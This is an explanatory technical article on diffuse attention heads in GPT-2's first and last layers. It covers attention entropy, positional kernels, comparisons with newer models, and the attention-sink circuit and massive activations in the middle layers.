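# What diffuse attention heads do in the first and last layers of GPT-2-style transformers

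## Attention heads, the residual stream and what "diffuse" means

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a stretch of text, each model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. All four are transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. At each point in the text, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current word and the words before it, and collects information from them in those proportions. Some heads put nearly all the weight on one word. In diffuse attention, a head spreads the weight over dozens or hundreds of words, and no handful of them takes most of it.

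In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, diffuse heads are most visible in roughly the first eight layers and in the very last ones. Researchers understand them less well than sharp heads. One hypothesis is that diffuse heads compute function vectors, summaries of the current task that later layers use. Evaluating this hypothesis requires some knowledge of what a head does, most of which can be written in a few lines of arithmetic.

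### Tokens and the residual stream

Before GPT-2 processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then keeps one running vector at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

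The rest of the network is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability of coming next.

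*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that in a transformer without MLPs, the residual stream is a linear combination of the embeddings and the head outputs. GPT-2 has MLPs, which are nonlinear, but their outputs are added to the same sum as separate terms. A vector that a head adds in the first layer therefore stays in the sum through the last layer, unless a later component's output cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and MLP neurons do this.

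### What one head computes

Take a single head and a single position *i*, with stream vector $x_i$. The head's work there has five steps.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at every position *j* by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j$, and by $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j$.
2. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key (64 in GPT-2, so the divisor is 8).
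3. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The model has to predict those tokens, so it cannot have access to them.
4. A softmax turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The masked positions get zero.
5. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$ that brings it back to the width of the stream, and adds it to the stream at position *i*.

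In symbols, with $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* and $h_i$ for what the head writes:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

The divisor in step 2 makes attention more diffuse by shrinking the scores. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push a softmax towards putting all the weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because a softmax in that state passes back almost no gradient.

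The four matrices act only in two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from there, and they call this pair the OV circuit. They justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear map and the QK weights are not used.

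A head's QK circuit alone determines how widely its attention spreads, so two heads with the same flat pattern can write entirely different things if their OV circuits differ.

Heads in the same layer also work independently of one another. This is hard to see in the original description, which stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but that is mathematically equivalent to each head adding its own vector. It therefore makes sense to ask what one head contributes, and to remove its vector and see what changes.

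### Four tokens, two heads

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat down" and two heads write to the residual stream at the last token, which can attend to all four tokens. To keep the example small, the stream is only two numbers wide. Both heads have the same OV circuit, so they differ only in their attention patterns.

| Token | Vector after the OV circuit | Weight from head A | Weight from head B |
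|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 4) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| cat | (1, −6) | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| sat | (3, 5) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| down | (2, −1) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| **Output** | | **(1.04, −5.74)** | **(2, 0.5)** |

Head A writes a vector close to the one for "cat", and its attention weights clearly show where the information came from. Head B writes the average of the four vectors, (2, 0.5), which is not the vector of any token in the text.

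Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common. The first number is positive for all four tokens, so it keeps its size, while the second varies in sign and mostly cancels. Likewise, if fifty vectors point in unrelated directions, their average is only about a seventh (1/√50) as long as a typical vector, but any component that all fifty share keeps its full size.

Changing one token also has little effect on an average. If "dog", with vector (1, 6), replaces "cat", head A's output changes from (1.04, −5.74) to (1.04, 5.90), while head B's changes only from (2, 0.5) to (2, 3.5). Head B's change is a quarter of the difference between the two words' vectors, and with fifty tokens it would be a fiftieth.

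Head B's pattern requires equal scores, while Head A's requires a score for "cat" about 4.6 higher than the others, since $e^{4.57}$ is about 97 and 97/(97+3) is 0.97. In a long text, with 1,023 competitors at equal scores, the same lead would give "cat" under 9% of the weight, and getting back to 0.97 would take a lead of about 10.4. A sharp pattern over a long text therefore requires a strong and specific match between query and key, whereas a head whose queries and keys barely interact will produce a flat pattern automatically. This means we can't tell from flatness alone whether training has shaped a head into an averager or its QK circuit has learned very little.

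### The GPT-2 models

The four sizes differ in depth, in the width of the stream and in the number of heads.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Stream width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gives the layer counts and widths. The head counts come from the explainer site Brain Drip and are consistent with those widths, since the width divided by the number of heads is 64 in every size. A single head in GPT-2 XL therefore passes only 64 numbers from a stream of 1,600. By convention, layer and head numbers start at zero, so L0H6 is head 6 of the first layer, and the last layer of GPT-2 XL is layer 47.

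All four models handle at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Only the mask in the attention formula depends on word order, so the model needs another source of information about position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions and adds it to the token embedding at the start. The toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position information only to the queries and keys, not to the stream, so findings about those models do not always apply to GPT-2. GPT-2 also uses layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each set of heads and each MLP. The formulas here omit this step.

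For the first layer this makes the scores unusually transparent. The stream there is just a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$, so, before the division by 8, the score between positions *i* and *j* splits into four parts:

$$e_i^{T}We_j+e_i^{T}Wp_j+p_i^{T}We_j+p_i^{T}Wp_j,\qquad W=W_Q^{T}W_K$$

The last part depends only on the two positions. If it dominates, the head has the same attention pattern on every text. If that pattern is also flat over some window, then, layer normalization aside, the head can pass on which words occurred in the window but not their order, because the OV circuit is linear and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

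Heads in the last layer have no heads above them, so only the final MLP and the unembedding receive their output. Their output at each position can therefore change only the prediction at that position. By contrast, a first-layer head in GPT-2 XL has 47 layers of heads above it, any of which may use its output.

### Why the sharp heads came first

The heads that researchers understood first each attend to one position. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it to the current position. A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token. An induction head attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to, so that after "A B … A" the model favours B.

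*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test that any head can pass or fail on a repeated string of random tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words rather than single tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard examples for GPT-2 small: L2H2 and L4H11 for the previous token, L0H1 and L3H0 for duplicates, and L5H5 and L6H9 for induction. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once and measured each head's average attention weight on the token one place back, 100 places back (the duplicate) and 99 places back (the token after the duplicate).

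Each of these scores measures the attention weight on a position the experimenter chose beforehand. A diffuse head will score low on all of them, and the low scores don't show what it does.

Wang and colleagues ran into a mild form of this difficulty while tracing how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called one of the heads involved, L0H10, a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it attended to the earlier occurrence of the repeated name but also gave noticeable weight to the tokens in between. Their random-token test did not detect it, and on ordinary web text it mostly attended to the current token. But it did contribute to the circuit they had identified. With L0H1 and L3H0 already removed from that circuit, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 1.66 on average, and removing L0H10 as well cut the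 difference to 0.60. By the same measure, L3H0 contributed less than half as much, although its attention pattern was much tidier.

When they introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging reduces the "effective resolution" of attention, and they gave each layer several heads partly to make up for that. The same loss of resolution makes diffuse heads harder to interpret. If a head is sharp, its attention pattern shows which source token it reads from, so one can guess its function and check the guess. A diffuse pattern doesn't single out a token, so one has to examine what the averaged vectors have in common after passing through the OV circuit and which later components use the result.

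The second of these is easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer toy model relied on just one head in the layer below, which attended mainly to the previous token, but a software bug had affected the measurement. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. That head's attention pattern alone gave no sign that it played a part in induction.

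## Where GPT-2's attention is diffuse, and how that is measured

Attention in the first and last layers of GPT-2 XL differs from attention in the middle layers, and prompts of only a few tokens are enough to show it. One way to measure this uses about forty such prompts. Some are fragments that the model has memorised, such as ".co.", which it completes with "uk". Others are stock English phrases, and others call for a fact, such as the capital of Wales. The measure is how much attention the final token gives to the first token, to the prompt's subject and to itself in each of the 48 layers, averaged over the prompts.

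In roughly the first eight layers, attention is spread fairly evenly. It then shifts quite sharply to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, seemingly in every head. It stays there through the middle of the network and becomes even again only in the last layer or last few layers.

The preference for the first token persists in longer prompts. On 800-token passages from two books, the first token's share of attention drops over the first fifty positions but still averages about a quarter past position 512. An even spread over 512 tokens would give the first token 0.2%.

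GPT-2 small has a similar layout. The first token gets little attention in the first three or so of its 12 layers and more than half of all attention after about layer 5. But the early layers look less diffuse than those of GPT-2 XL when examined head by head. A layer can give little attention to the first token without spreading its attention evenly, because each head may attend sharply to something else.

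Measurements on forty handwritten prompts can show where attention is diffuse, but not what it is for. The suggestion that the early layers use even attention to work out syntax or join word fragments was explicitly speculative, and these measurements don't test it.

### Attention entropy

Comparing heads requires a number for how even a pattern is. The usual choice is attention entropy, which for position *i* is

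$$H_i=-\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0 bits when one token gets all the weight, and $\log_2 n$ bits when *n* tokens share it equally. In the earlier four-token example, head A has an entropy of 0.24 bits and head B has 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally weighted tokens, which is 1.2 for head A and 4 for head B.

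Whether a head counts as focused or diffuse can depend on whether the measurement includes the first token. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and divides the other 20% equally among 100 later ones, its entropy is about 2.05 bits, equivalent to an even spread over four tokens. Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 raises the entropy to 6.6 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 100 tokens. Including the first token is useful for measuring where the attention goes overall, while excluding it helps show how the head treats the rest of the text. The GPT-2 XL measurements included it, so a head like this one would look focused in them.

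### Positional kernels and the effective token count

Entropy measures how diffuse a head's attention pattern is on a particular text. High entropy can come from a head that attends broadly on every text or from one that had nothing specific to attend to in this one. The positional kernel isolates the part of the pattern that doesn't depend on the text.

Split the key at position *j* into a vector $P_j$ that depends only on the position and a remainder $C_j$ that carries the content. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the unnormalised attention weight has two factors:

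$$\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)=\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot P_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\times\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot C_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Call the content factor $c_{ij}$. The kernel $K_{ij}$ is what a softmax gives when it sees the positional scores alone, and the actual attention pattern is the kernel reweighted by content:

$$K_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot P_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{K_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{m\le i}K_{im}\,c_{im}}$$

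In the first layer, the kernel is the attention pattern the head would have on a text made of one repeated token. It follows almost directly from the weights, because layer normalization rescales the embeddings by a nearly constant amount.

In later layers, $P_j$ has to be estimated. Running the model on about 500 texts and averaging the keys at each position recovers $P_j$ up to a constant that the softmax ignores. This works only if the average content is the same at every position. That assumption fails at the start of a text, where many later heads place attention they don't use elsewhere, so the calculation leaves out about the first five positions. It can also fail where the model computes a position of its own, such as the number of the current sentence. Beyond the first layer, a kernel is therefore a useful approximation rather than an exact part of the head.

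The effective token count reduces a kernel to one number:

$$N_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}$$

If *m* positions share the weight equally, each has weight 1/*m*, the squares add up to 1/*m*, and the count is *m*.

Two kernels show how the count and the entropy behave. The first decays exponentially with a constant of 50 tokens, so each step back multiplies the weight by $r=e^{-1/50}\approx0.980$. On a long text, the weight *d* tokens back is $(1-r)r^d$, and the squared weights sum to $(1-r)/(1+r)\approx0.01$. The kernel's entropy is very close to $\log_2(50e)$. The second is uniform over 400 tokens.

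| | Exponential decay, constant of 50 tokens | Uniform over 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the current token | 2% | 0.25% |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Effective token count | about 100 | 400 |
| Entropy | about 7.1 bits | about 8.6 bits |
| 2 to the power of the entropy | about 136 | 400 |

Both measures give 400 tokens for the uniform kernel. They differ for the decaying kernel, because squaring the attention weights gives the heavily weighted nearby tokens more influence and the long tail less. Entropy is logarithmic, so a fourfold difference in the effective token count appears as only 1.5 bits. Two diffuse heads can therefore have similar entropy even if one covers a paragraph and the other a page.

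If the tokens contribute independent values with variance $\sigma^2$, their kernel-weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the effective token count. With a count of 100, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of that of a single token's value.

### The kernels of the four GPT-2 models

Maps of each head's effective token count exist for all four GPT-2 sizes. They show three kinds of kernel: local ones that cover about the last five tokens, slowly decaying ones, and nearly uniform ones.

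In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, heads 3, 4 and 7 are local, heads 5 and 11 are close to uniform, and attention in the other seven decays slowly with distance. Layer 1 has a higher share of broad kernels, and many of its heads have almost the same attention pattern whatever the text. Layers 2 and 3 have many local kernels. GPT-2 medium follows the same sequence, and GPT-2 XL does to some extent.

The maps are better for comparisons within a model than between models, because the texts are 512 tokens long for GPT-2 small, 256 for medium and XL, and 128 for large. A uniform head can therefore reach a count of 512 in GPT-2 small but only 128 in GPT-2 large.

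Broad kernels also occur in middle layers, which complicates the picture of diffuse ends and a focused middle. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, for example, the induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 have nearly uniform kernels. Because the calculation leaves out the opening tokens, a middle-layer head can give most of its weight to the first token and still have a broad kernel over the rest, like the 80% head above. The outer layers of GPT-2 XL may therefore stand out partly because their heads don't concentrate on the first token, and not because their kernels are unusually broad.

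### Averages over ordinary text

Measurements on a large corpus can check the results from both the short prompts and the kernels. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it over 97%. Vig and Belinkov treated this as attention that falls on the first token when no other token is relevant, so they removed it and rescaled the remaining weights before calculating entropy. They skipped any position that gave the first token more than 90% of its attention, because the remainder was too small to be reliable.

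Without the first token, many heads in layers 0 and 1 had high attention entropy. One head in layer 0 spread its attention roughly evenly over all the previous tokens. Heads in the initial layers also gave the first token little attention when it was included, which matches the results from the short prompts.

Vig and Belinkov also measured how far back each head reaches. Their attention distance is the average number of tokens between the attending position and the attended one, weighted by attention:

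$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}}$$

where the sums also run over all the sentences. Distance was shortest in layers 2 to 4, which largely overlaps with the band of local kernels. The two results come from different texts and different calculations, so the dip after the first two layers is probably real. Distance was greatest in the deepest layers.

However, a head can attend to distant tokens without spreading its attention widely. Across heads, the correlation between distance and entropy was 0.61, so each accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other. L5H1 had the greatest mean distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. It attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart. The long distances in the deepest layers are therefore weak evidence that attention there is diffuse.

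Another of their measures helps distinguish diffuse heads from each other. For each pair of positions, they compared the attention weight in a given sentence with the average weight over all sentences. A head whose weights barely differ from the average has a pattern that depends on position, not content. Many heads in the initial layers had such patterns, including the flat one in layer 0. The kernel maps would lead us to expect this, but the comparison used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so it can't show how these heads behave on a long text.

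In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) report more recent overall averages for GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 simple children's stories of 64 to 256 tokens and compared the model with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer version trained to imitate it.

| Average over heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.001 bits | 2.094 bits |
| Effective support | 11.19 tokens | 12.14 tokens |
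| Weight on the most-attended token | 0.507 | 0.493 |

So a typical head puts half of its attention weight on one token, which is far from diffuse. Faumi and Sumanathilaka do not mention excluding the first token, so much of that half may go to it.

The paper doesn't define effective support, but its figure of 11.19 would be compatible with a mean entropy of 2.001 bits, which is equivalent to about four equally weighted tokens, if each head's entropy was converted to a number of tokens before averaging. A few very diffuse heads raise that average much more than they raise the mean entropy. If half the heads had an entropy of 0 bits (one token) and half had 4 bits (16 tokens), the mean entropy would be 2 bits, but the mean number of tokens would be 8.5.

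DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, but its attention is about equally diffuse. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched the two models' layers by relative depth, pairing first with first and last with last, the average entropy change per head was −0.007 bits and the attention patterns had a mean cosine similarity of 0.894. When they matched layers by number, the similarity fell to 0.631. This suggests that a layer's spread is more closely related to its relative depth than to its number. But the evidence isn't independent, because DistilGPT-2 started training as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2.

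### How the measures mislead

Averaging the attention patterns in a layer can show spread that none of its heads has. If each of the 25 heads in a GPT-2 XL layer put all its weight on a different token, every head would have an entropy of 0, but the average of their patterns would have an entropy of 4.6 bits. Averaging the entropies instead avoids this error but still hides the differences between heads. These differences can be large. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the layer with the highest entropy also had heads that behaved very unevenly.

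Short prompts make it hard to tell broad attention heads from local ones. They limit the measured spread of a broad head, since a ten-token prompt allows at most 3.3 bits of entropy. The two example kernels have effective token counts of about 100 and 400 on a long text, but 46 and 50 on a 50-token text, and 19.7 and 20 on a 20-token text. Short prompts also make local heads look broad. A head that divides its attention equally among the last five tokens covers most of a six-token prompt but under 1% of an 800-token passage. The short prompts used with GPT-2 XL therefore can't show whether its early heads average over a phrase or a page.

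Attention entropy can also rise within a single text because the text gets longer. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, attention entropy rose between the first fifth and the last fifth of the generated text in every model. Each new token raises the maximum possible entropy, so some increase would be likely even if the heads' behavior didn't change.

A head with a broad kernel can still have a sharp attention pattern, because the kernel leaves out content. L0H5 in GPT-2 small is a duplicate-token head, although its nearly uniform kernel makes it look like an averager on the map. If its kernel is uniform over 400 tokens and a duplicate has a content factor 1,000 times that of any other token, the duplicate gets 1,000/1,399 of the weight, or 71%. The broad kernel means only that L0H5 can find a duplicate anywhere in the text. L5H1 also has a nearly uniform kernel, but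 its measured entropy is among the lowest in the model. Identifying a head that really averages requires both a broad kernel and content factors that vary little from token to token.

All these measures also ignore the length of the vectors that a head adds up. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes this case with BERT, an earlier model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads gave very large weights to punctuation and to the markers that its tokenizer inserts around each passage, but measurements that included vector length showed that these tokens contributed little.

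*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. So even when a head's attention is perfectly uniform, and its entropy is therefore as high as possible, its output can mostly reflect one token. For example, if a head gives 2% to each of 50 tokens, and one of them has a value vector of length 20 while the others have unrelated vectors of length 1, the long vector contributes 0.4 and the other 49 together contribute only about 0.14.

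### Whether newer models have the same layout

Later models handle position differently from GPT-2. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the final token's attention in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA3.2-1B on 11 tasks, from school mathematics to questions about long documents. They divided the entropy by the maximum possible for the text, so 0 means all the attention is on one token and 1 means it is spread uniformly.

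In all three models, on all the tasks, entropy fell sharply over the shallow layers, rose and fell again through the middle layers, then rose in the deep layers before a final decline. The diffuse start therefore isn't unique to GPT-2.

In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, Chen and colleagues found four heads whose normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 on every task. All four are in the first two layers (L0H0, L0H6, L0H11 and L1H5, counting from zero). Dividing entropy by its maximum doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, however. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an even spread over the square root of the number of tokens, which is about 9 tokens on the shortest task and 61 on the longest. Chen and colleagues also describe these heads as selective, because they attend to many tokens across the whole text but favour the ones relevant to the problem. This is different from averaging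 all the preceding tokens.

Disabling the four heads lowered the score on one set of mathematics problems from 27 to 5, on another from 32 to 7, and on a general knowledge test from 50.5 to 18. Disabling random sets of three or four heads never lowered any of these scores by more than 7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that high-entropy heads are hubs for gathering information.

The controls don't establish that entropy causes the damage. Three of the four heads are in the first layer, and no random set includes more than one first-layer head, so the damage may come from losing much of that layer. One random set includes L1H5, a high-entropy head that the sampling should have excluded, yet the mathematics scores with that set were 24 and 32, close to normal.

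Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a 16-layer model from scratch on 20 billion tokens and tracked the entropy of every head. In layer 1, the first layer in their usual numbering, every head's attention stayed close to uniform throughout training, while heads in other layers became less alike. Entropy doesn't show whether heads with such flat patterns are doing useful averaging. Chen and colleagues left the layer out of their method because its heads never differentiated.

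Some models also have diffuse attention beyond the early layers. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, attention was most diffuse in layer 1, but layers 7 to 10 also had some of the highest entropy.

The diffuse attention in GPT-2 XL's last layers has weaker parallels in other models. In the three models Chen and colleagues studied, entropy rises in the deep layers but falls just before the output, whereas GPT-2 XL's attention becomes more even there. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the three heads with consistently very low entropy, L27H3, is in the last layer. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a pattern closer to GPT-2's in Llama-3-8B. On short prompts about chemical elements, entropy was lower in the later layers than in the middle ones, except in the final layer. But that result comes from a single prompt template and from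 attention averaged over heads, and the paper describes the low-entropy layers as the more evenly distributed ones, when lower entropy means more concentrated attention.

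## Why the spread appears at both ends: the attention sink in the middle layers

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In GPT-2, it is the first token of the text. Heads in the middle layers put so much weight on this token that little remains for the others, while heads in the first and last layers mostly do not. An explanation of the diffuse attention in those layers therefore has to include why the sink is missing there.

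The sink is usually explained by the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when its query matches no earlier token. Spreading that weight evenly would add an average of unrelated words to the residual stream, whereas giving it all to one token with a short value vector adds almost nothing. For this reason, Vig and Belinkov used the term "null attention" for attention to the first token.

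In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues tested the role of the softmax by training small language models with sigmoid attention, which weighs each token separately and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1. No sink emerged in models of up to a billion parameters, although sinks do emerge in similar models with a softmax. They also report that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, as the account requires. The trained models follow the design of LLaMA, a later family from Meta, so the sigmoid result supports the account for transformers in general, but for GPT-2 only by analogy.

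### How strong the sink is

Vig and Belinkov measured 57% of attention in GPT-2 small on the first token. Some of that is expected, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. Their sentences averaged about 28 tokens, and if every position in a sentence of that length divided its attention evenly among the tokens available to it, the first token would receive 14% of the total. The measured share is about four times that.

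Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) made a stricter measurement in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, mathematics problems and computer code. They counted only attention from the second half of each text in layers 3 to 10. On average, the first position received 56.3% of that attention, compared with the 3.4% it would receive if attention were spread evenly.

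The sink weakens as the text gets longer, because attention is divided among more tokens. Suppose a head's score for the first token is 5.14 higher than its score for every other token. The first token then gets 85% of the weight in a 30-token text, 25% in a 512-token text and 14% in a 1,024-token text. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads in GPT-2 XL gave the first token more than a fixed share of the weight as the text got longer.

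Short prompts could also create an artificial sink. A head that normally attends hundreds of tokens back can't do so in a ten-token prompt, so its weight might go to the first token instead. The 800-token book passages suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because the first token still received about a quarter of the attention on average at positions past 512. But position 512 is only halfway through GPT-2's 1,024-token context, and two books are a small sample.

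### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in GPT-2 small to specific weights. Their account depends on a detail that the earlier formulas left out. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each query and key, so that $q_i=W_Qx_i+b_Q$ and $k_j=W_Kx_j+b_K$. The score, before the division by 8, then has four parts:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)+(W_Qx_i)\cdot b_K+b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_j)+b_Q\cdot b_K$$

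The second and fourth parts are the same for every attended position *j*, so they cancel in the softmax. The third part, $\Delta_j=b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_j)$, depends only on the attended position, so it shifts that position's score by the same amount for every query. In most heads of layers 3 to 10, $\Delta_j$ is far larger for the first position than for any other. It becomes this large in four steps.

1. GPT-2 adds the learned vector for the first position, $p_1$, to the embedding of the first token. The causal mask lets this position attend only to itself, so no later word can affect its vector at any depth.
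2. The MLP in layer 0 transforms $p_1$ into a vector with three extreme entries. Of its 768 numbers, those with indices 138, 378 and 447 each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. The residual stream carries these entries into the later layers.
4. In those layers, $W_K$ turns the three entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the head's query bias $b_Q$. Their dot product is $\Delta_j$, so the first position gets a high score whatever the query.

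The second step is approximate because Ran-Milo and colleagues computed what the MLP does to $p_1$ alone, with no word present. To check this, they measured how $p_1$ changes the MLP's output when a real word is present. The two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at the first position (1 means the same direction). When they included layer 0's attention and layer normalization, the median similarity dropped to 0.76, so the simplified calculation captures most of what the layer does but not all of it.

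They then disrupted parts of the circuit while the model ran, and added controls that should have no effect.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Mean weight on the first position | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of the first two positions | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 | 17.5% |
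| Set every query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Control: swap the unprocessed position signals instead | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Control: zero the first token's word embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Control: zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100% |

The sink barely depends on the word in first position, since erasing that word leaves the sink at 99.7% of its strength. It depends heavily on the position signal, but only after the MLP has processed it. The query biases account for roughly half of the sink. Without them, the first position still gets more than seven times an even share of attention, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

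However, the table measures only attention to the first position, so it doesn't show that disrupting the circuit makes attention diffuse. Moving the processed signal to another position moves the sink there, so after some of these changes, middle-layer heads may concentrate on a different token rather than spread their attention like heads in the first and last layers.

The circuit also doesn't explain why the sink takes several layers to appear. Layer 0 writes the signal, but the first token receives little attention in the first three or so layers of GPT-2 small. Ran-Milo and colleagues left those layers and the last one out of their averages because they wanted to explain the sink where it is strong. They noticed that later MLPs process the position signal in a similar way, though more weakly, so the signal may need several layers to build up.

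Evidence from GPT-2 medium supports the same conclusion. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrains GPT-2 models to work without layer normalization and also measures the ordinary models. It reports that in the ordinary GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. The jump comes from attention, not from an MLP, so the larger models may build their sinks differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied only the smallest GPT-2, so we can't assume their circuit explains why the change in GPT-2 XL comes at about layer 8.

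Other architectures build sinks differently. Many models with strong sinks have no query biases, and sinks also appear in transformers without position embeddings or without MLPs. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks meet some general computational need, but they do not claim to know what it is.

### Massive activations and the last layer

The three extreme entries are massive activations, a term from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for single numbers in the residual stream that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. GPT-2 has them only at the first token.

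Massive activations barely change from one text to another. When Sun and colleagues replaced those in LLaMA2-7B with their average values, the model predicted text as well as before. When they set just four of them to zero, its predictions collapsed. The model therefore depends on these activations as constants that carry almost no information about the text.

Layer normalization is the reason a few large numbers can change a token's key so completely. Suppose a vector has 1,600 numbers, the width of GPT-2 XL, and one of them is 3,000 while the others are around 1. Normalization divides everything by about 75, so the large number becomes 40 and the others shrink to about 0.013. The vector's information about the word is now negligible, and the head receives nearly the same input on every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this effect in newer models, where a few early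 MLPs produce the massive activations. Those MLPs are designed differently from GPT-2's, but GPT-2 also normalizes the stream before each set of heads.

This suggests that attention in the last layer may be diffuse because some late component cancels the massive activations, making the first token look ordinary again so that it attracts less attention. Sun and colleagues examined 25 language models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, and reported that massive activations generally appear in the early layers and disappear in the last one.

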